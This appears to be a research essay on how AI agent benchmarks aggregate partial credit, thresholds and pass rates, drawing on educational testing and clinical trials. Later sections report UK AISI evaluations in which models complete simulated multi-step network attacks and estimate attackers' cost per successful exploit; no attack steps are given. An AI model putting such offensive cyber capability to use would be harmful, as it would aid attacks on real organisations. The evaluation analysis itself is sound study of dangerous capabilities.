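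The covariance is negative when the agent does worse on the larger checkpoints, so either measure can give the lower score. For example, an agent that completes a three-step checkpoint but gets only three steps right in a nine-step one scores 0.67 on the average fraction and 0.50 on the fraction of steps.

One of Comet's slide decks scored 54% on the average fraction and 59% on steps, but only 14% on complete checkpoints. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* calls the deck a visual mess and practically unusable. Of the three scores, the one for complete checkpoints best matches that verdict, but one deck isn't enough to show that this holds in general.

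Even a full pass is harder to get on some tasks than on others, though it may mean "finished" on all of them. KNOWS tasks have 9 to 70 steps. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 9-step task 63% of the time and a 70-step task 3% of the time.

### Repairs and their costs

Mandatory requirements, like those in Bank-World, ensure that a high score at least covers the essentials. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, asks whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an agent's changes. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, the maintainers divide the criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting the change, and non-blockers such as readability. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.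 The average score is then

$$\bar{R} = p\,q$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that clear every blocker and $q$ is the average score of those attempts.

Failed attempts no longer add anything to the average, so it can never exceed the pass rate. But the score combines the pass rate with the average quality of passing attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which still gives failed attempts zero. It could have passed 65% of the time with an average quality of 0.70, or 50% of the time with an average of 0.91. A separate pass rate would distinguish these cases. Cognition published one for the earlier version 1.1, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the score.

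Blockers also shift the debate to which requirements are essential. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves the same as it would with the approved solution, but the attempt fails a blocker and scores zero. The maintainers have a sensible reason for this blocker, since a later change to the function would not affect the whole message. But a user who only needs a working program might reasonably give the attempt most of the marks.

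Errors by the grader also matter more when criteria are mandatory. A wrong verdict on an optional criterion changes the score by a few points, while one on a mandatory criterion can fail the whole application. In JoyFrontBench, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 83.5% of individual criteria. If the disagreements were independent, the judge would match the humans on all four criteria of a typical task only 49% of the time. Qiao and colleagues have not yet tested how often the judge and the reviewers agree about whole applications.

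Cognition also tries to make partial scores meaningful. Each task's author writes four solutions aimed at scores across the whole range and checks that the rubric distinguishes between them. The author also tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. This process takes more than 40 hours per task. It makes the scores within a task more trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that 0.6 on one task is as good as 0.6 on another. Scores on different versions of the benchmark are not interchangeable either. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1, and Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the older version to 45.5% on the newer one, while the model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%.

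A milder repair gives extra weight to completion. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, awards half of the score for the share of checkpoint points earned and the other half only if the agent completes the task:

$$R = 0.5 \times \text{share of points} + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}]$$

Half of the score is for progress and half is for completion, so an agent that earns nine points out of ten scores 0.45, and one that earns all ten scores 1. No unfinished attempt can reach 0.5, so meeting any threshold from 0.5 upwards means the agent completed the task, whichever task it is. Scores below 0.5 are no more comparable across tasks than before. The equal split is a judgement, and a user who can finish the agent's work by hand may prefer to give progress more weight.

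Designers can also correct for checks that pass before the agent has done anything. On the invoice task, an agent that does nothing leaves the original invoices unchanged and makes no duplicate payments, which earns it 2 points out of 12, or 0.17. If $R_0$ is the score for doing nothing, a designer can rescale the task score so that doing nothing earns 0 and full marks still earn 1:

$$R' = \frac{R - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

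The earlier attempt that scored 0.65 on this task then scores 0.58. On a task where doing nothing earns 0.50, a raw score of 0.65 becomes 0.30.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu et al., 2025) recommends testing such trivial agents. In its best-known example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because some customers made requests the agent was supposed to refuse. To fix this, the grader would need to check that the agent understood the request and explained the refusal. Subtracting 38 points from every model's pass rate would not work, because a good agent and an idle one pass those tasks for different reasons.

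Rescaling also has problems. An agent that deletes the invoices can score below 0, and a designer who raises such scores to 0 treats damage the same as inaction. If $R_0$ is close to 1, small differences in the original score become very large, much as log-ratio scores do when the reference barely beats the baseline. Doing nothing is also only one of several simple strategies, and a fixed pattern of guesses or an empty template may score higher.

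### Estimating the difficulty of each step

Educational testing has an older approach, which is to estimate from the results how hard each score level is. In the graded response model that Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, the probability that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ reaches level $k$ on task $i$ is

$$P(\text{score reaches level } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_{ik})}}$$

Here $b_{ik}$ is the difficulty of that level on that task, and $a_i$ describes how sharply the task separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Each task has its own difficulties, so 0.8 can be harder to reach on one task than on another. Suppose $a_i$ is 1 on two tasks, and reaching 0.8 has a difficulty of 0 on one and 2 on the other. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of reaching 0.8 on the first task and a 27% chance on the second.

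Geoff Masters's partial credit model of 1982 looks at neighbouring levels instead. Among test-takers who end up at either level $k-1$ or level $k$, the probability of the higher level is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta_{ik})}}$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is the difficulty of that particular step. This can show, for example, that going from 0.2 to 0.3 is easy on a given task while going from 0.8 to 0.9 is hard.

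Both methods need far more data than most agent benchmarks have. A school test may have thousands of candidates, while Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench had 17 models with one attempt each. If no model reaches a level, researchers can tell only that the level is hard, not how hard. Both methods also assume that a single ability explains performance on every task, which is doubtful when one agent is good at spreadsheets and another at debugging.

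These models can put scores on a common scale of difficulty, but they don't measure how valuable each task is. Sending the summary email is easy, but the manager may need it more than a difficult currency conversion, so somebody still has to decide how much each task is worth.

### Full marks on the wrong checks

All of these repairs change how a benchmark combines its checks, so they cannot help when the checks leave out something the user needs. An attempt that passes every check scores 1 and counts as a success at every threshold, even if the work is poor.

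In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* tested this on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed all the tests, and found that the projects could not accept any of them as they were. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation.

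Changes that passed the tests still seemed to need less repair. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four that passed, compared with 42 minutes each across all 15. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The repair times are rough guesses, and the 26-minute average covers only four changes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of those. Human reviewers are evidently a noisy standard too, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the maintainers'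 acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automatic tests. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

The maintainers also rated each change's progress towards being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. When METR counted every change with at least 80% progress as a success, the adjusted results were very similar, so rejections over trivial flaws do not fully explain the gap. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

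The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today.

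## How does the choice of measure change the apparent pace of progress?

Suppose a new model scores higher than its predecessor by the same small amount $\delta$ on every task. Its average score rises by $\delta$. Its pass rate rises only through the tasks on which the old model missed the threshold by $\delta$ or less:

$$S_{\text{new}}(\tau) - S_{\text{old}}(\tau) = S_{\text{old}}(\tau - \delta) - S_{\text{old}}(\tau) \approx \delta\, f(\tau)$$

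Here $f(\tau)$ is the density of the old model's scores at the threshold, which is also the steepness of its success curve there. If 12% of the tasks have scores within a band 0.1 wide around the threshold, the density is 1.2, and adding 0.02 to every score raises the pass rate by about 2.4 percentage points. The same improvement therefore looks larger when more scores lie near the threshold. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where many scores fall just below 0.95, adding 0.10 to every score would raise the pass rate by 8.7 points at a threshold of 0.95 but by 2.8 points at 0.85.

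Over several releases, steady improvement can look like an acceleration or a slowdown. In this example, scores out of 100 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and each release raises the average by 5 points:

| Release | Average score | Pass rate at 55 | Pass rate at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31% | 2% |
| 2 | 55 | 50% | 7% |
| 3 | 60 | 69% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | 84% | 31% |
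| 5 | 70 | 93% | 50% |
| 6 | 75 | 98% | 69% |

At a threshold of 70, the gain per release grows from 4 points to 19. At 55, it shrinks from 19 points to 4.

Real improvements are rarely this even, and gains on a model's worst tasks may not move the pass rate at all.

### Tasks with many steps

A pass rate can also climb suddenly because success requires many things to go right at once. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the agent carries on after a mistake, the average share of steps it gets right is $p$, and its full-pass rate is $p^{20}$. The last column shows the average share if the first mistake ends the attempt.

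| Success per step | Average share of steps | At least 18 of 20 steps | All 20 steps | Average share if a mistake ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 68% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 92% | 36% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 99% | over 99% | 82% | 90% |

From the second row to the last, the average score rises by 9 points and the full-pass rate by 70. Raising the success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.81 adds only 0.3 points to the full-pass rate, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds 8. The average rises this much less than the full-pass rate only when the agent can recover from a mistake or skip the step. If a mistake ends the attempt, the average also rises a lot.

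*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule. If a model gets each of $k$ fields right with probability $s$, its expected score is $s^k$ when the grader requires every field to be right. In tests on trained models, scores jumped on items with several fields and rose gradually on items with one.

The formula relies on the steps succeeding or failing independently. An agent that always fails the same step out of 20 also averages 95% but never completes the task.

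Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, connect this arithmetic to the computing power used in training. If a language model's average loss per token (a measure of how badly it predicts text) is $L$, it gets a token right with a probability of about $e^{-L}$, and an answer of $T$ tokens with a probability of about $e^{-LT}$. The loss falls smoothly as a power of the computing power $C$, so

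$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-A\,C^{-\alpha}\,T}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of computing power, this is an S-shaped curve: accuracy stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off.

On the upper part of the curve, the error rate is roughly $LT$, so halving the error rate requires halving the loss. Under one widely used scaling law, that takes about 90 times as much computing power. The first halving might raise accuracy from 90% to 95% and the next from 95% to 97.5%, so progress seems to slow even though the error rate halves each time. METR suggests measuring reliability as $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, the "number of nines", which is 1 at 90%, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. It also notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more to a user than going from 40% to 45%.

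### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for several years about whether sudden jumps in benchmark results are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do.

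In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, traced many of the jumps to the choice of measure. For example, if an addition problem counts only when every digit is right, small models score almost nothing and larger ones suddenly succeed. When the researchers gave credit for each correct digit instead, the ability grew gradually with model size, as Quanta Magazine describes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same argument with a pass rate. Even if a score $Z$ improves smoothly, the probability that it exceeds a threshold $\tau$ can appear to jump sharply.

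However, some jumps remain even under a smoother measure. Du and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), compared models by training loss instead of size. They found that some abilities appeared once the loss fell below a threshold, and that this threshold remained when they used continuous measures.

In later experiments, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models of the same size on addition from different random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. If researchers train only one model at each size, chance can therefore determine whether progress looks sudden or smooth. The average over many runs can rise smoothly with size as more of them land in the high-scoring group, even if hardly any score in the middle.

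*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in Pythia, a family of public language models, and offers some evidence about the cause. The researchers could bring out an ability before it appeared naturally by altering a few of a model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another. Sudden gains in ability are compatible with a smooth overall loss, because a model that acquires a thousand small skills suddenly but at different times still appears to improve steadily.

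The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. That seems right. A jump in a pass rate and a smooth average are equally weak evidence about whether ability changed suddenly.

The other reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the jump may be what matters in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum gains little from nine correct digits out of ten. For that person, the model does become useful suddenly, and the smoother measure is valuable mainly if it helps predict when that will happen.

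*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tried to make such predictions from signals inside the model. It forecast when induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in the text, would form during training. The method raised no false alarms in 18 training runs where the capability could not develop, but this result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. An induction head is also much simpler to forecast than an agent's ability to finish a week's work.

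### Percent proficient

The same problem arose in American schools when the No Child Left Behind Act made the percentage of "proficient" pupils a central measure. Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, and Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, showed that trends and gaps in such percentages depend on the cutoff score and can even reverse when the cutoff moves.

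Holland compared two ways of measuring the gap between two groups. The vertical gap is the difference in the percentage above a cutoff. The horizontal gap is the difference in score between pupils at the same percentile of each group. To see how they can disagree, suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, their averages are one standard deviation apart, and both groups improve by half a standard deviation. The horizontal gap does not change. The vertical gap depends on the cutoff:

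| Cutoff | Groups above it, before | Gap | Groups above it, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (the weaker group's original average) | 84% and 50% | 34 points | 93% and 69% | 24 points |
| High (one standard deviation above the stronger group's original average) | 16% and 2% | 14 points | 31% and 7% | 24 points |

A newspaper using the low cutoff would report that the gap had narrowed by 10 points, while one using the high cutoff would report that it had widened by about as much.

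*Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data* (Olson, 2002) describes Holland's charts of mathematics scores among fourth-graders in one US state. In 1996, more than half of the pupils from low-income families scored below the "basic" level, compared with about 23% of the others. In 2000, the figures were about 40% and 15%. The gap at that cutoff fell from more than 27 percentage points to about 25.

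Those percentages alone do not show that the poorer pupils were catching up. If both groups had normal distributions with the same spread and both gained 0.3 standard deviations, the shares below basic would have fallen from 52% to 40% and from 23% to 15%, which fits the reported figures. The better evidence comes from the rest of the distribution. At the 30th percentile, the gap fell from 26 points on the test's scale to 20, and the charts showed a smaller gap in 2000 than in 1996 along the scale as a whole. (Horizontal gaps need no cutoff, but they do depend on the scale of the scores.)

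### Are cheaper models catching up?

Claims that one group of AI models is closing in on another have the same weakness. Fogelson and colleagues compare leading models, whose developers spend more on computing power every year, with models trained on a fixed budget, which improve only through better hardware and methods. They prove that the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, if more computing power never lowers the score. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap can persist or grow.

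For example, suppose both models start with an error rate of 40%. Each year, the cheaper model's error rate falls to half its previous level, and the more expensive model's falls to a quarter. Their accuracy differs by 10 points after one year and by 4.4 points after three, so the cheaper model seems to be catching up. But it makes twice as many errors as the more expensive one after one year and eight times as many after three. Users who can tolerate a few errors will soon be indifferent between the models, but the difference will still matter to users for whom every error is harmful.

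One way to avoid choosing a scale is to measure the gap between models in time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much earlier the leading closed models reached the same results as the best open-weight models. On short security tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On a long simulation, it performed as well as one released nearly seven months earlier. These lags would stay the same if the scale were stretched or compressed, but they still depend on the choice of tasks. AISI treats the long simulation result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

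### Simulated networks

AISI's long attack simulations show how much the choice of measure matters for warnings. The institute builds artificial company networks and counts how many steps of an attack a model completes. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck usually earns nothing for the rest.

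AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the results in April 2026:

| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Whole network completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network. Its average rose by only six steps, and most of that rise came from the completions themselves. Three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6. The average therefore moved mostly at the same time as the completions, not before them. (With ten attempts each, luck could also have played a part. If the two models were equally good, all three completions would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten.)

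The earlier averages did give some warning. Until April, every model would have scored zero on a count of completed networks, but Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps showed that a model could already get halfway. However, a model that averages 16 steps could have any completion rate from zero to 50%. If every step were equally hard, it would complete the network about 22% of the time. Opus 4.6 never completed it, perhaps because a few steps were much harder than the rest. GLM-5.2, for instance, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Someone who knew only the average could reasonably have expected models to complete the network eventually, but could not have reliably estimated when they would.

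AISI's tests of single skills showed progress earlier. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. The timing of the first completion also depended on the token budget. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress then.

After April, more models quickly began to finish the network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to do so. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, up from three, though with so few attempts the increase could be chance. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the simulation on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models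 now match frontier cyber performance*. The average therefore had little room to rise, even if the next models were much better.

AISI had meanwhile built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The developers' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show what the public versions would do against a defended company.

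Neither measure had given adequate warning of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's high average on the old network did not carry over to the new one, and its count of zero successes there could not show how close its successors were. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

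## Which measure suits which decision?

The best summary depends on how much an unfinished task is worth to the person making the decision. Suppose a finished task is worth $100, and a person can repair an unfinished one. Two models attempt 100 tasks. Model P finishes 40 and nearly finishes the other 60, scoring 0.8 on each. Model Q finishes 60 and produces nothing usable on the other 40, scoring 0 on each. P has the higher average score (0.88 against 0.60), but Q has the higher full-pass rate (60% against 40%).

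| Cost of one repair | Value of P's work | Value of Q's work | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 40 × $100 + 60 × $80 = $8,800 | $6,000 | P |
| $150 | 40 × $100 = $4,000 | $6,000 | Q |

When a repair costs $20, a near miss is worth $80, and the average score identifies the better model. If a repair costs $150, more than the task is worth, the user throws near misses away, so the full-pass rate is the right measure. The two models tie when a repair costs about $67. The repair cost effectively sets the user's value function, which determines how much weight each part of the success curve gets.

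Sometimes the user can't throw a bad result away. If model P has already sent 60 slightly wrong payments, somebody has to correct them at $150 each, and P's work is worth only $1,000.

The example also assumes that the user knows which results are unfinished, but finding out takes time. In a 2026 note on measures of agent capability, METR describes a formula from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. An expert reviews the model's single attempt and does the job by hand if the attempt isn't good enough. If the attempt takes time $M$, the review takes $V$, the job by hand takes $H$, and the attempt is good enough with probability $w$, then

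$$\text{expected time} = M + V + (1 - w)H$$

For a job that takes a person 100 minutes, with 5 minutes for the attempt and 15 for the review, the model saves time only if $w$ is above 20%. The formula counts the full human time for every failure, including near misses. Someone who can repair near misses quickly should replace $H$ with their own average repair time.

The cost of checking also helps explain why reliability can gain value as it nears 100%. Suppose that checking a result costs $10, a repair costs $20, and an error that nobody catches costs $300. Going from 40% to 45% reliability raises the value of a $100 task by $1, from $78 to $79, because the user still has to check everything. Going from 95% to 100% raises it by $11, from $89 to $100, because the user can stop checking. (With these numbers, checking stops being worthwhile at about 96%.)

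### How designers justify a threshold

A threshold can come from an expert's pass mark, the minimum useful result, human performance or convention. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass mark. The research part of the benchmark has 60 public problems in physics, chemistry and biology, written by working scientists, each with a 10-point rubric. A response succeeds if it earns at least 7 points. Because the scientists calibrated the problems so that 7 to 8 points meant a successful solution, the threshold means roughly the same thing on each problem.

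But Wang and colleagues did not test people on the problems, so nobody knows how often a competent scientist would reach 7. A fixed threshold also treats all points as interchangeable. One problem asks for an equation describing waves in a plasma. The general equation is worth 1 point and the condition for the waves to become unstable is worth 1.5. A response could in principle miss both and still succeed with 7.5, although an error in the equation would probably lose it other points too.

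The best models in the paper succeeded on 25% of attempts. Their average could have been anywhere from 1.75 points to more than 7, depending on how close the other 75% came to succeeding. Wang and colleagues note that the rubrics also allow other thresholds or an average.

The 0.95 threshold in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench is closer to a convention. Li and colleagues call it relaxed, but that doesn't explain why they chose 0.95. On a task with fewer than 20 equally weighted yes-or-no checks, it allows no failures, so it is as strict as requiring full marks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the choice made little difference to the leader, GPT-6 Astra, which passed 37 tasks at 0.95 and 33 at full marks. A conventional threshold is less of a problem when results at other thresholds are also reported, as they are in both versions of the benchmark.

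*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, scores each task out of 10 using 20 half-point criteria. An attempt succeeds if it meets the minimum scientific requirements for answering the task's research question, whatever its score. An attempt could therefore score 9.5 and fail because the missing half point was essential, while a lower-scoring attempt succeeds. This approach seems best when an expert can name the essential requirements in advance, but somebody has to do that for every task.

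Designers can write down the threshold before testing, whatever its source. In COMPOSITE-STEM, a benchmark of 70 science tasks, each task has a written "contract" that specifies what the grader checks, how it judges each criterion, how it combines the results and what score counts as a pass (Waters, Nuzzi and Looram, 2026).

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses thresholds based on human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The study used 170 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours.

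Some of these tasks have continuous scores, which the researchers turn into passes and failures. For most of them, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were trying to reach. For seven machine learning research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The researchers then fit a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

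Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability of success is 50%.

OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success were typically four to six times shorter, which would be about 22 minutes for o3. Extrapolating the same curve to 99% gives o3 a horizon of about half a minute, but Kwa and colleagues consider their set of tasks too small to measure a horizon even at 95%, since that would take many more tasks with almost no grading errors.

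Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the continuous scores. This made better use of the eight-hour research tasks, which most models rarely passed. But it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, about the same as the stronger o3 has under pass-or-fail scoring. They think this version overstates the horizons of recent models, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time.

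METR's note describes another continuous version that avoids this problem. It compares the agent's score with the scores people reach after different amounts of time. Suppose people score 0.3 on a task after two hours, 0.5 after four and 0.7 after eight. An agent that scores 0.5 has done the equivalent of four hours of human work. If the pass mark were 0.7, the same score would count only as a failure.

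According to METR, converting an agent's score into the time people need to reach that score is much more statistically efficient than grading pass or fail. But it requires evaluators to measure how people's scores rise over time, which is much harder than measuring a single point. The conversion is also a problem when people's progress levels off. If people score 0.70 after eight hours and 0.72 after 40, an agent that improves from 0.70 to 0.72 goes from one working day to a working week. Pass or fail is a natural choice when extra human effort has no effect until the task is suddenly done.

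### What medicine settled on

Clinical researchers have argued about the same choice for decades. In a painkiller trial, they can report the average fall in pain, or they can do a "responder analysis", in which they count each patient whose pain fell by at least a set amount, such as 30%, as a "responder" and compare the shares of responders.

Snapinn and Jiang argued in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (2007) against using a responder analysis, which counts the patients who reach a cutoff, as a trial's main test. Like a threshold on a benchmark, a cutoff discards information. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% probability, a trial that compares averages needs 526 patients per group. A trial that counts responders needs 827 per group with the best possible cutoff, and 4,053 with a cutoff that only 2% or 3% of patients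 reach.

Most cutoffs are also arbitrary. With a 5% cutoff for weight loss, a patient who loses 5.1% of their body weight counts as a responder and one who loses 4.9% doesn't, though the results are hardly different. Snapinn and Jiang accept a cutoff when it triggers a real decision, such as surgery or admission to hospital.

Their most important objection is that a responder analysis does not show whether a benefit is large enough to matter, although its supporters hope it will. A significant difference in response rates shows only that the difference is not zero, and a large enough trial can detect a trivial one. A patient who improves on the drug also may not have improved because of it. If 30% of patients respond to the drug and 30% to a placebo, the drug probably caused none of the responses.

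The argument for counting responders is that the average may describe few actual patients. If a drug greatly helps some people and does nothing for the rest, the average suggests a modest benefit for everyone. *Numbers needed to treat calculated from responder rates give a better indication*, a study of arthritis trials, concluded that the shares of patients with 30%, 50% and 70% pain relief are much more informative than the average difference in pain. The "number needed to treat" is how many patients must take the drug for one extra patient to respond. If 50% respond to the drug and 30% to the placebo, that number is 1 / 0.2, or 5.

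The compromise is to fix one cutoff in advance and also show the results at all the others. In 2006, Farrar and colleagues proposed a graph for pain trials that plots the share of responders at every possible cutoff, which is a success curve for patients. The FDA, the US drug regulator, advised companies in *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) to define a responder before the trial, and proposed also showing the cumulative distribution of responses. Its final guidance dropped an earlier idea, the "minimum important difference" between groups. According to C-Path (2013), a nonprofit that works on drug development, one reason was that the gap between two averages can hide important changes in individual patients.

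A trial of tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, used both a single cutoff and a full curve. The main test in *Tetrodotoxin for Moderate to Severe Cancer-Related Pain* counted a fall in pain of at least 30% as a response. The researchers also plotted the results for every other cutoff, and the curves for the drug and the placebo were well separated along the whole range. Choosing 20% or 50% instead would therefore not have changed which group did better.

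Snapinn and Jiang advise testing for a difference on the original scale, then judging its importance from the average, several cutoffs and the full distribution. This advice carries over well to benchmarks. Benchmarks even have an advantage over this kind of trial, because they can give every task to both models and to an agent that does nothing, whereas each patient receives only the drug or the placebo.

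### Choosing a product

For a buyer, the price of each attempt matters as well as the repair cost. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* estimates these prices from list prices, without discounts for text that the model has already processed. If a task is worth nothing until it scores at least 0.95, and failures cost nothing beyond the price of the attempt, the best choice depends on what a finished task is worth:

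| Model | Cost per task | Passed, of 77 | Best choice when a finished task is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan Hy4 | $3.71 | 15 | about $19 to $290 |
| Kimi K3 | $32.09 | 17 | never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | 32 | about $290 to $5,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | 37 | more than about $5,100 |

The other 11 models cost more than Hy4 and passed no more tasks. The last boundary is rough because it depends on a lead of only five tasks, which could be luck.

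The threshold also affects which models look like good value. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* marks a model as efficient if no other model is both cheaper and at least as successful. Kimi K3 is efficient when a pass requires a score of 0.95 but not when it requires full marks, because several of its passing scores fall just short of full marks. Even at 0.95, it is never the best buy in the table, so an efficient model may not be the right choice for any buyer.

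A buyer can also save money by stopping early. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved. Across all the models, the cost per solved task, including money spent on failures, rose from $90 in the first hour to $708 in the third.

### Comparing methods and tracking progress

A researcher testing whether a change to a model's training helps is usually looking for a small effect. The average score is usually the better main measure for this decision, unless the scores cluster near 0 and 1.

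Both methods also need the same budget, and the result may depend on its size. On the 47 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* that do not involve reconstructing a program, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, Sol was slightly ahead, at 0.58 to Astra's 0.56. Comparing scores at several budgets shows whether a method reaches a higher score or only reaches the same score sooner.

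To track progress over several years, researchers need a scale with no upper limit. A time horizon can keep growing as long as harder tasks are added, but equal steps on it need not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in the first range would be weak evidence of equally fast growth in the second.

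### Judging a dangerous capability

Full success on the harmful task matters most when judging whether a model can already do something dangerous, and a low pass rate may not be reassuring. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the security company Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In one of its tests, a model had to exploit a mistake in the use of cryptography. It succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost only $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In a harder test that involved moving through a network, it succeeded in about 4% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success, and many criminals could afford either amount.

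This measure is useful for assessing attackers who can keep trying against many targets. Irregular points out that it is less useful when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or cuts off the attacker's access. In that case, the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more.

If a model never succeeds, readers need to know how many attempts it made and how much money was spent. Zero successes in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. With zero successes in 100 attempts, that limit falls to about 3%. Partial credit can then help show whether the model is close to succeeding, especially if evaluators also report the best attempts and the steps where the agents got stuck.

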